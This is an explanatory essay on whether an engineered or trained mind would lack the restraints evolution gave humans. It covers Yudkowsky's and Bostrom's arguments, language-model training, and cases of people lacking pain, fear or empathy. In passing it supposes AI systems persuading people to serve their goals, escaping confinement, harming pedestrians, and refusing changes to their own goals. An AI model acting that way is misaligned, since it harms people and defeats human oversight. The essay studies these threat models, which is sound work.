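# Would an artificially built mind lack the constraints that evolution gave humans?

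## What is the argument, and how are today's artificial minds made?

A recurring argument in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the origin of human motives. Natural selection gave people *evolved constraints*, which are traits such as satiety, fatigue, fear, empathy and guilt that limit what they want, how long they pursue it or what they will do to get it. It also gave them *evolved drives*, which are traits that push them towards things such as food, status or survival. Engineers do not work as natural selection does, so a mind they make might lack these evolved constraints.

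The argument usually comes as a single story about a ruthless and inscrutable machine that can talk anyone into anything. It contains three separate claims:

- The restraint claim: a mind built by engineers would lack the evolved constraints of a human being.
- The opacity claim: the people who built it could not foresee how it would reason.
- The influence claim: it could get people to serve its goals merely by talking to them.

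Writers combine these claims because each removes a safeguard against the others. A system without restraint would be less worrying if its makers could read its plans in advance and correct them. If they could not, they might still contain it by letting it act only through people who are free to refuse, but that safeguard fails if the system can persuade those people to comply.

But any of these claims can be true while another is false. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no fear or fatigue, but its programmers understood its code and it could not hold a conversation. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, followed simple text-processing rules, and users who knew its limits still credited it with understanding. Humans have all their evolved constraints, yet they are opaque to one another and often persuasive. An experiment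 on persuasion therefore neither supports nor weakens the claim about restraint.

### From 2001 to 2025

The argument owes much of its present form to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on it since 2001 at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His early version was largely reassuring. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what an AI would do if somebody punched it on the nose. A human body responds with adrenaline and clenched fists before the person thinks. A young AI, he suggested, might register an unexpected bad event and decide to stand somewhere else next time. Before deciding to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that it was aimed at "itself", and that people throw fewer punches when they expect one in return. Even then, it would feel no urge to retaliate and would do so only where this served goals it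 already had. Yudkowsky's general principle was that complex functional adaptations "don't materialize in source code".

Yudkowsky applied the principle to selfishness too. He argued that every human goal revolves around an "I" because selection acted mainly on individuals. An artificial mind's goals would revolve around an "I" only if a programmer designed them that way on purpose. He called absences of this kind one of the only reasons why a friendly AI is possible at all.

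By the same principle, an artificial mind would also lack traits that people would want it to have. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and regards congestion as bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, not from malice but because it had never occurred to it that this is bad. Anyone who uses this argument to conclude that a machine would not seek dominance or revenge must therefore also accept that it would lack empathy and mercy.

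All three claims appear in the chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He based the restraint claim on the breadth of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, in which humans fill one tiny corner. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) concludes that "AIs" are too varied for anyone to say what all of them will do. On opacity, the chapter contrasts engineers with alchemists. Nobody can predict what an arbitrary program computes, but chip designers can make a chip that multiplies reliably because they keep to designs they understand. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would instead create AI by accumulating working algorithms without understanding how they operated together.

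The influence claim gets the least support there. Yudkowsky complained that people who hear the word "intelligence" picture a gifted professor, good at chess or mathematics, and forget that a machine might also be "superhumanly persuasive". He listed this among other neglected abilities but gave no evidence for it. Elsewhere he tried to supply some with the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it.

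Two further points in the chapter help distinguish the claims. The first is what Yudkowsky named the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to reason that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. This reasoning leaves out whether the machine has any motive to bake them. Likewise, a system's great ability to persuade does not show that it would use that ability against anyone, which depends on its goals and on what restrains them. The second point is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city knows where the car will end up but cannot predict a single turn. The opacity claim therefore has a mild form, in which makers cannot foresee the steps of a system's reasoning, and a much more alarming one, in which they cannot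 foresee the outcome either.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in Lawfare's assessment of the book, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. In 2006 Yudkowsky had described a mind that nobody understood as one path to catastrophe, which careful engineers could avoid. He and Soares now described it as the industry's ordinary product, and they titled the book's second chapter *Grown, Not Crafted*.

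### Two opposite errors

People usually predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for why this works. Suppose a trait requires ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the rest. Then only one individual in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) has the complete trait. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if its parts become nearly universal one after another, which is why all humans share the same basic emotions and one human brain is a fair model of another.

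It is a poor model of anything else, but people use it anyway. *Anthropomorphism* means expecting human properties in something that is not human. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil that Yudkowsky cites, participants firmly professed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Other participants heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer and also humanised it strongly, though less than the first group had humanised God. Saying that a mind is alien evidently does little to stop people from picturing it as a person.

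The opposite error is to assume that a machine must be rigid and without imagination. Yudkowsky and Soares call it *mechanomorphism* in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is Kasparov, who told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him at chess, because intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, and Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and lost the next one a year later. Deep Blue evaluated positions only crudely, but it searched ahead through enormous numbers of continuations and so found moves that looked inspired.

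Deep Blue thus lacked much of what Kasparov thought it lacked, but it still beat him. A machine without a human faculty may achieve what that faculty achieves in humans some other way. The same could be true of the faculties that restrain people. An AI without empathy might read people's feelings accurately enough to exploit them, but an AI without guilt might keep to its rules for some other reason.

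Yudkowsky and Soares reject both errors, even where the errors would lead to their own conclusion. They dismiss the idea that AIs will resent unpaid work and turn on humanity, because it assumes human emotions. They also reject the scenario in which an AI carries on with its task until everyone is dead, without ever grasping that people wanted something else. In their view, a capable enough system would know exactly what its operators meant, but they fear it would not care. The traffic controller of 2001 fits this view less well, because it had never occurred to that system that killing is bad.

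The restraint claim can also involve the second error. The inference "It is a machine, so it has no scruples" relies on a stereotype. A sound argument for the claim has to start from how engineers made the particular machine.

### Three senses of "built"

In Yudkowsky's early work, a programmer designs the mind piece by piece. His lecture *Creating a New Intelligent Species* (2006) describes the programmer as standing *in loco evolutionis* (in the place of evolution), as well as in the place of a parent. The programmer chooses for the AI what evolution chose for humans: which emotions it has, how intense they are, what brings it pleasure or pain, and whether it feels either at all. A mind made this way has a sense of guilt only if the programmer designs one.

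Engineers can also train a system without human examples, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, and nobody designed its style of play. A mind made this way would have human-like restraint only if the learning task happened to reward it.

The AI assistants and agents now in use belong to neither of these kinds. Their developers train them on human writing.

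### How developers make a language model

Today's AI assistants are built on a *large language model*, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next.

In *pretraining*, the first phase, developers have the network predict each next word in a vast body of mostly human writing and penalise it for poor predictions. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that followed. If the text reads "after the night shift she was too tired" and the network gave "tired" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; with a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. A procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight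 slightly would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After trillions of words, the network predicts human writing well, including what people write when they are exhausted, frightened or ashamed.

Early models such as GPT-2 received no other training, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*. Newer ones go through *post-training*, the later phases that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Much of this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them to provide a reward signal, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, another AI model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether the answer to a computer-generated mathematics problem is correct. An automatic check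 gives credit for the right answer however the model reached it. In this respect post-training resembles how AlphaZero learned, so present systems start from human writing but also learn things that no human writer showed them.

Developers turn a model into an *agent* by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as to search the web or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as new text, and the model then outputs its next command. The loop contains nothing like tiredness. It ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the software reaches a limit that a developer set.

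Engineers never write down what the system should value or how it should reason. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the work to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why does gradient descent matter?* that experts know a great deal about the growing process but very little about the inner workings of what grows. Even the process involves guesswork. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, they quote the researchers who introduced SwiGLU, a network component, and offered no explanation for its success beyond "divine benevolence".

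The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being opaque. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, researchers who study the insides of such models at the leading laboratories flatly rejected this claim.

On 8 July 2025 Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to call itself MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the difference between builders who instruct a system to behave like that and builders who cause the behaviour by accident while pushing the system in some other direction. They allow that both instruction and accident can play a part in such failures, so the episode is weaker evidence for the opacity claim than a controlled experiment would be.

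### What training on human writing changes

The move from designed to trained minds strengthens the opacity claim, because developers no longer start from a design they understand. It probably strengthens the influence claim too. A language model learns to predict writing that includes sermons, sales letters and quarrels, so nobody has to program an ability to persuade.

If a programmer writes a mind by hand, the restraint claim follows almost at once, because guilt is complicated machinery and the mind would not have it unless someone put it there. Gradient descent, however, keeps whatever internal machinery helps to predict human writers, and human writers have evolved constraints. Something like those constraints could enter the mind through the text, even though the mind did not evolve and no programmer decided to add them. So we cannot conclude that a mind has no such limits just because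 natural selection did not make it.

A network trained to predict human writing does not necessarily have human limits itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one person. For example, an actress can learn to predict every drunk in a bar while staying sober. The persona selection model is more hopeful. It holds that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many human-like characters, and post-training selects one of them. Both are hypotheses about what gradient descent produces inside the network, and a description of the training procedure is not enough to decide between them.

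## Which limits did evolution place on human motivation?

Evolved constraints fall into three groups, according to what they limit:

- Quantity: satiety and diminishing returns limit how much of a thing a person wants.
- Persistence: fatigue, boredom, pain and fear limit how long a person keeps at something, or stop them from starting.
- Conduct towards others: empathy, guilt, shame and a reluctance to kill limit what a person will do to someone else.

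Much of the harm that these constraints limit comes from evolved drives to dominate, gain status, take revenge and favour one's own group. None of the constraints is absolute. Hungry people steal, soldiers kill and marathon runners keep running through pain. A constraint works by making an act unpleasant, and a person with a strong enough reason can put up with that.

### Signals that stand in for natural selection

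Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, which is too late to help an individual animal that has eaten a poisonous berry. The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term *vicarious selectors* for inner signals that stand in for natural selection by making an animal reject a bad action before it kills. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a poisonous berry whose bitter taste makes the animal spit it out and survive.

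These signals come in layers. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn bush, but someone who sees the bush and imagines the thorns can walk round it without feeling any pain. The layers that evolved later are more abstract and let an organism anticipate events further ahead. In humans, learned associations, beliefs and social norms supplement them. Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy, and Heylighen stresses that its many partly independent signals each assess one aspect of a situation and are never added up into a single score. He also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. If that is right, many human wants had limits from the start, rather than starting out unlimited and being restrained later.

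Such a signal is only a proxy for survival and reproduction, and it can go wrong. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that squirrels hoard nuts because they feel compelled to, probably with no idea that winter is coming. In a few studies, squirrels left more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak if researchers have silenced it. The human taste for sugar once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food.

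Heylighen grants that such errors happen, but argues that natural selection eliminates animals that make them systematically and has added further signals to catch errors caused by older ones. This is a good answer for an environment that stays the same for many generations, but it does not help much when technology changes the environment within one or two, as happened with junk food.

### How much people want

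Satiety is the clearest limit on how much people want. A full stomach and hormones from the gut reduce the desire to eat. An animal's first meal of the day may prevent starvation, but a fifth adds only a little fat, and every hour of foraging exposes the animal to predators and takes time from rest or mating. Selection therefore favours an appetite that fades as the animal eats. Body temperature and salt intake have stricter limits, because too much is as dangerous as too little.

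Satiety does much less to limit how far people will go for goods that have no healthy maximum, such as wealth and status. Nothing in the body registers that a person has enough money. The desire for status is even harder to satisfy because status is relative, so when one person rises, others fall behind and have a reason to catch up.

### How long people persist

It is less obvious why filling in forms is exhausting than why muscles tire. One explanation is that mental work uses up some physical resource. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes another. The mental mechanisms for tasks such as planning and concentration can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use, which economists call an *opportunity cost*. On this account, the brain compares the costs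 and benefits of carrying on, and a person experiences the result as effort. This feeling motivates them to use those mechanisms for something else.

Daydreaming is a convenient example of the next-best use because it is pleasant and always available. A hard memory task leaves less room for it than an easy one, so the model predicts that the hard task will feel more effortful. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity over a simulated workday, the model also predicts that people who keep working for a fixed reward will gradually put in less effort. In the model, this motivational fatigue is separate from the tiredness that follows a night without sleep.

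Several rival accounts also hold that mental effort has a drawback, but they disagree about what it is. Boksem and Tops argue that the brain weighs the energy it spends against the value of the result, while Shenhav and colleagues hold that mental control has a drawback of its own. In Hockey's model, a tired person who cares enough about the goal can keep up their performance by trying harder, which causes discomfort, or can accept a worse result. Researchers still debate whether any resource is really depleted, according to *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*.

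Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject cost accounts of effort. They define the experience of effort as what a person feels when resisting a signal such as hunger, pain, fatigue, boredom or anxiety. They use two examples to argue against cost accounts. Suppose that reading a difficult book is worth 10 units to someone and watching television is worth 5. Reading feels like an effort until the book becomes gripping and its value rises to 15, although television is still worth 5. To explain the change, a cost theorist has to say that effort depends on the cost relative to the benefit. But suppose that someone cycling up a steep hill to a party worth 10 units hears that Beyoncé has arrived, which raises its value to 1,000. The cost is now tiny relative to the benefit, but the climb still feels like an effort.

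The drawbacks of an option often influence a decision without causing any feeling of effort. A child who stops doing homework to watch television risks a teacher's rebuke, but watching television does not feel effortful.

These objections count against any theory that derives all effort, physical and mental, from a single comparison. They are weaker against the opportunity-cost account of mental work, which fits the case of the book well. Holton and Holton also start from signals such as fatigue and boredom, which leaves open why those signals arise when they do. Opportunity cost may be part of the explanation. If fatigue is the exhaustion of a bodily resource, an artificial mind without that resource would not tire. But if fatigue reflects the value of doing something else, any mind that can do only a few things at once has some reason to stop.

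Boredom looks like a related signal. Under Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), a foraging animal should leave a patch of food when the patch's yield falls to the average rate the animal can get across the whole habitat, including travel time. Suppose a bird averages 10 berries a minute overall, and a bush yields 30 in the first minute, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The bird should leave after about three minutes, even though berries remain. Boredom may prompt humans to move on in a similar way. In 2012, the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues instead described boredom as a failure of attention, in which a person wants to be absorbed in something but cannot manage it. Both accounts could be true, since the first concerns what boredom is for and the second how it comes about.

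Pain can stop a person from pursuing a goal they still want. It makes them move away from danger, rest a broken limb while the bone heals and avoid the same injury next time. Fear can stop them before they are injured, though often there is no danger. Running from a rustle in the grass uses little of an animal's energy, but ignoring a predator can be fatal, so selection favours fear that gives many false alarms.

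### Why people restrain themselves towards others

Limits on conduct towards others are harder to explain. If an animal gives up food so that another can eat, it should leave fewer offspring, and its generosity should die out with it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed when this does not follow. A gene that makes its carrier help can spread if

rB > C.

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, which is roughly the probability that the recipient carries the same gene through a common ancestor. The gene loses *C* through the helper and gains *B* only if the recipient has it too, so its average gain through the recipient is *rB*.

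Suppose an act of help lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. For a full sibling, *r* is 0.5 and *rB* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favors helping. For a cousin, *r* is 0.125 and *rB* is only 0.375, so selection would not favor helping unless the benefit exceeded 8. Biologists call this process *kin selection*.

Because no animal calculates its genetic relatedness to others (*r*), selection can work only through signals that usually go with kinship, such as having grown up together. These signals produce affection, and empathy may have begun this way as part of parental care. Because the signals are imprecise, people also love adopted children and feel for strangers, which is partly why some writers regard human kindness as a historical accident.

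Robert Trivers proposed *reciprocal altruism* in 1971 to explain cooperation between unrelated people, which kin selection does not explain. An individual can gain by helping a non-relative who will return the help later. Suppose that two people can each help the other whenever they meet, that helping takes *C* = 1 from the helper and gives *B* = 3 to the other, and that after each meeting they will meet again with probability *w*. If both always help, each gains 2 per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. Someone who accepts help and gives none gains 3 once, after which the partner refuses to help. Steady helping is better if *wB* > *C*, which here means that *w* must be greater than 1/3. If *w* is 1/2, steady helpers gain 4 on average, but if *w* is 1/5, they gain only 2.5, which is less than the cheat's 3.

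The partners also need to be similar in power. If the weaker one can offer help worth only 0.5, a stronger partner who gives up 1 to get it loses each time, however often they meet. A stronger partner may also take what it wants, and then threatening to withhold help has no effect. Reciprocity gives people a reason to treat their equals and neighbours well, but much less reason to be fair to strangers they will never see again or to people who cannot retaliate.

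Trivers thought that guilt evolved partly because it prompts a cheat to make amends before the partner breaks off relations. Shame may protect a person's reputation among people who might help them. A reluctance to kill would have similar advantages, since an attacker in a small group risked injury, revenge from the victim's family and the loss of a useful partner. There is some experimental evidence for this reluctance. In 2012 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues had volunteers carry out pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face. The volunteers knew it was harmless, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do it or made a similar nonviolent movement. This shows that the aversion is partly automatic, but not that it is innate, because adults have also been told all their lives not to hurt people. The same uncertainty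 affects most evolutionary accounts of moral emotions.

### Evolved drives that cause harm

Selection for cooperation had limits, and competition also produced motives. Heylighen traces the desire for domination to competition over scarce resources. In many social animals the strongest member of a group eats first, and he sees the same instinct in human competition for wealth, power and status, and in the wars and coups that have resulted. He also describes organisms as concerned, at the most basic level, only with themselves and their offspring. That leaves out much of what kin selection and reciprocity explain, but it fairly describes how rivals often behave.

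Revenge plausibly has a function too, because a reputation for taking it makes a person a less attractive victim, even though the act itself gains nothing once the injury is done. Favouring one's own group follows easily from reciprocity, since people are more likely to meet members of their group again than outsiders.

Harmful drives and restraints are hard to separate by origin. Anger at a cheat helps sustain cooperation, and loyalty to friends can make cruelty to their enemies feel like a duty. Selection can still change the balance between drives and restraints, as breeders have done with domestic animals.

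### People who lack one of the constraints

A few medical conditions show what happens when a single constraint is missing. The simplest is the inability to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) begins with the case of a ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who performed street theatre, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house.

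The researchers then studied six children in three other families who had never felt pain. Their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal, and they could feel touch and tell hot from cold. All of them had badly bitten their lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the end third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The cause was a broken gene for a channel that nerve cells need to transmit pain. When the researchers put the mutated gene into cultured cells, the current through the channel was no greater than background.

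Knowledge could partly make up for the children's lack of pain. The older ones had learned which events should hurt, and acted as if in pain after a football tackle. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months and had stopped by the age of five, after adults taught her and reasoned with her. But teaching comes later than a reflex and covers only dangers somebody has thought of. When the girl broke a bone in her foot at four, her lack of a pain response contributed to a wrong diagnosis and a delay of weeks before an X-ray. The effect on survival is less clear. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families they studied, while *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists injuries among the causes of a shorter life expectancy in affected children.

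A lack of fear causes different problems. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help to trigger fear, in a woman known as S.M. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes what happened when researchers took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but she held one for more than three minutes, never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and asked 15 times to touch a larger snake that staff had told her was dangerous. The researchers also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew to be dangerous, she said she was curious.

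In a haunted house, S.M. led a group of strangers, laughed at the actors who jumped out at her and frightened one of them by poking him in the head. Her IQ was normal and she could feel happiness, anger and disgust. She had survived hold-ups at knifepoint and gunpoint, and had almost died in an act of domestic violence. Living in a poor, high-crime area contributed to these dangers, but Feinstein and colleagues also found that she had great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them. Unlike the British girl, she had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it.

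S.M. could still feel some fear. In a later experiment, she and two other patients with similar brain damage inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. The researchers expected them to stay calm, because experiments on mice had suggested that the amygdala detects the gas. But *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports that all three panicked. They gasped and tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Fear can evidently be triggered in more than one way, and brain damage can disable one while leaving another intact.

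People with psychopathy mainly lack the constraints that protect others. Psychologists usually assess the condition with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, on which a score above 30 generally counts as high. High scorers tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive, and to lack empathy and remorse, according to *The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality*. Prevalence estimates vary with the definition. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* combines 15 studies with 11,497 participants and estimates 4.5%, while *Is it good to be bad?* cites estimates of 1–3% of the population and 20–30% of prisoners. The checklist counts past antisocial behaviour, which explains part of its correlation with crime.

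Yet most people with psychopathy are not in prison. Roughly 0.7% of adults in the United States are incarcerated. Even if 30% of those prisoners and only 1% of all adults have psychopathy, about four out of five people with the condition are free. Some of them may commit crimes without being caught, but self-interest, habit and the threat of punishment must restrain many who feel little guilt.

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* points out that psychopathy also involves reduced fear, and that people with psychopathy perform similarly to patients with amygdala damage on several laboratory tests. S.M., however, had no criminal convictions and was often a victim of crime. Her case suggests that an absence of fear does not by itself make a person predatory, though one case cannot prove it. Another test complicates the comparison with psychopathy. S.M. rated her current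 emotions 156 times over three months, and she consistently gave the lowest possible score to "guilty" and "ashamed", as well as to four words for fear and nervousness. She may have felt less guilt than other people, or had little to feel guilty about.

These conditions show that a person can lack one constraint and keep the others, along with their intelligence. The harm depends on what the missing constraint protected. People without pain or fear mostly get hurt themselves, while people without empathy and guilt more often harm others. But all of these people had a human body and most of the other human constraints, and they grew up among people who corrected them, so they are poor evidence for what a mind without any of these constraints would do.

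### What culture and institutions add

Much human restraint comes from other people. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) estimated that England's annual homicide rate fell from around 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to around 1 in the twentieth century. The medieval figures are uncertain, and better medicine explains some of the fall because more victims survive. But natural selection is unlikely to have caused such a large change in a few centuries. Courts, policing, schooling and changes in manners are more likely causes.

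Institutions also compensate for the weaknesses of reciprocity. Contracts let people trade with strangers they may never meet again, because a court can punish whoever cheats. Laws give the weak some protection against the strong, and police and judges replace private revenge, which tends to start feuds. Limits on working hours and terms of office restrict people whom fatigue or satiety would not have stopped.

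These arrangements depend in turn on traits that evolution gave humans. A fine deters people who want to keep their money, and prison deters people who value their freedom and have a limited number of years to lose. Disgrace hurts people who care what others think of them. Judges and police officers are human too, and a court can restrain a powerful offender only while enough of them are willing to enforce its decisions.

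## Would a mind designed from scratch lack those limits?

The argument that a built mind would lack evolved constraints is strongest when the mind's makers write it by hand or train it without human examples. The argument relies on why human minds resemble one another, on the enormous range of possible minds, and on the claim that intelligence doesn't come with any particular motives.

### Why human minds resemble one another

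In a species that interbreeds, complex mental machinery that depends on many genes has to be nearly universal. Evolutionary psychologists call this the *psychic unity of humankind*.

Yudkowsky (2006) lists joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise as examples of such machinery, and adds that people in every known culture show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists have since disputed the claim about faces. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see anger or a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that Western participants call fear. But the argument depends only on shared machinery, and people can share an emotion without showing it the same way.

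A built mind has no parents and does not interbreed, so it need not have the mental machinery that humans share. Yudkowsky thinks storytellers forget this. In the film *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith interrogates the hero coolly until stress makes him vent his disgust, with the facial expression a human would have. The writers assumed that he had human emotions and was suppressing them, but a program could be calm because it has no emotions.

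People also overlook how much machinery an emotion requires, because they already have it. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism are far simpler than a mind that can be angry, yet an angry god who throws lightning seems like the simpler explanation of storms.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI could be less like a human than an evolved alien would be, because the AI need not share the familiar motives that evolution would probably give the alien. These motives might include finding food, avoiding injury or protecting its young, and an alien from a social species might also resent free-riders or worry about its reputation.

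A built mind might still have human traits, because two things can share a feature without inheriting it from a common source. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, since there are only a few good ways to form an image. If there were similarly few good ways to do what guilt does, engineers or their training procedures might produce it too.

### How many minds are possible?

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them. He warns against saying that all minds do something or that none do, because any one of these possible minds could be an exception. He writes that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose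 cells share an ancient enzyme for producing energy.

The count exaggerates the variety of possible minds, because most descriptions of that length are noise that describes no mind, and many of the others differ only trivially. The warning about claims that cover the whole space applies to "no artificial mind could feel guilt" as much as to "every intelligent mind would feel guilt".

Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users*, doubts that "mind in general" is a coherent idea. Every mind anyone has studied belongs to an organism. In his view, AI theorists picked out isolated human skills and imagined a system built around them, rather than generalising from those minds. If he is right, the number of workable minds may be far smaller than Yudkowsky's number.

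### Does intelligence bring motives with it?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, intelligence would not guarantee that a mind discovers that cruelty is wrong and acts accordingly. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi for ever and making as many paperclips as possible.

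He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know that an act causes agony, and that people consider it wrong, but have no wish to avoid it. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom does not rely on him. Even if understanding a moral truth always gave an agent some motive to follow it, another desire might be stronger. An agent might also plan brilliantly but lack the faculty needed to understand moral truths in that way.

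Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins with theoretical agents such as AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and works out the best way to obtain whatever reward its designer specifies. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. This step is easier to accept for a machine like AIXI, whose goal is a separate component, than for a neural network, whose goal no programmer writes down.

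The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a truly general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals as well as pursue them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence must have this ability, since by definition it greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. But it would not necessarily change its goals after thinking about them.

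In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a mind designed from scratch might not lack those limits. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and is deciding whether to become a mind that seeks happiness. It correctly predicts that it would enjoy the change and never want to go back, but it declines because it also predicts that the universe would then contain fewer cubes. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

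Bostrom describes how an agent could gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify the change, if they can see its goals and will not deal with an agent that might break its promises. A mind that began without a conscience might therefore give itself part of one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples to the claim that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Promise-keeping would be one such case, but only if the agent has partners who can inspect its goals and who have something it wants.

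### Where empathy came from

People often wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction comes from how our ancestors predicted each other. They lived among allies and rivals, and benefited from predicting what others would do. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like the ones they were trying to predict. They could imagine having another person's wishes and knowledge, and let their own brain work out what that person would do. Because they could not fully separate this imagining from their own feelings, picturing someone else's pain hurt a little.

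An untrained neural network cannot understand people by imagining itself in their place, because it does not start out resembling a human brain. It has no toes and no pain signals, for example, so it cannot learn what a stubbed toe feels like by imagining stubbing its own. Training has to produce a model of people as different from the network, and that model can be accurate without giving the system any reason to care about them.

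Some independent evidence supports the part of this account that concerns humans. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. When these people watched videos of painful accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other viewers did. The account predicts this if people judge pain partly by imagining it. But the twelve recognised pain in faces about as well as anyone else, and those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. First-hand experience evidently helps people judge pain, but a person can feel for someone in pain without ever having felt pain. All twelve still had human brains, so the result does not show that a neural network could do the same.

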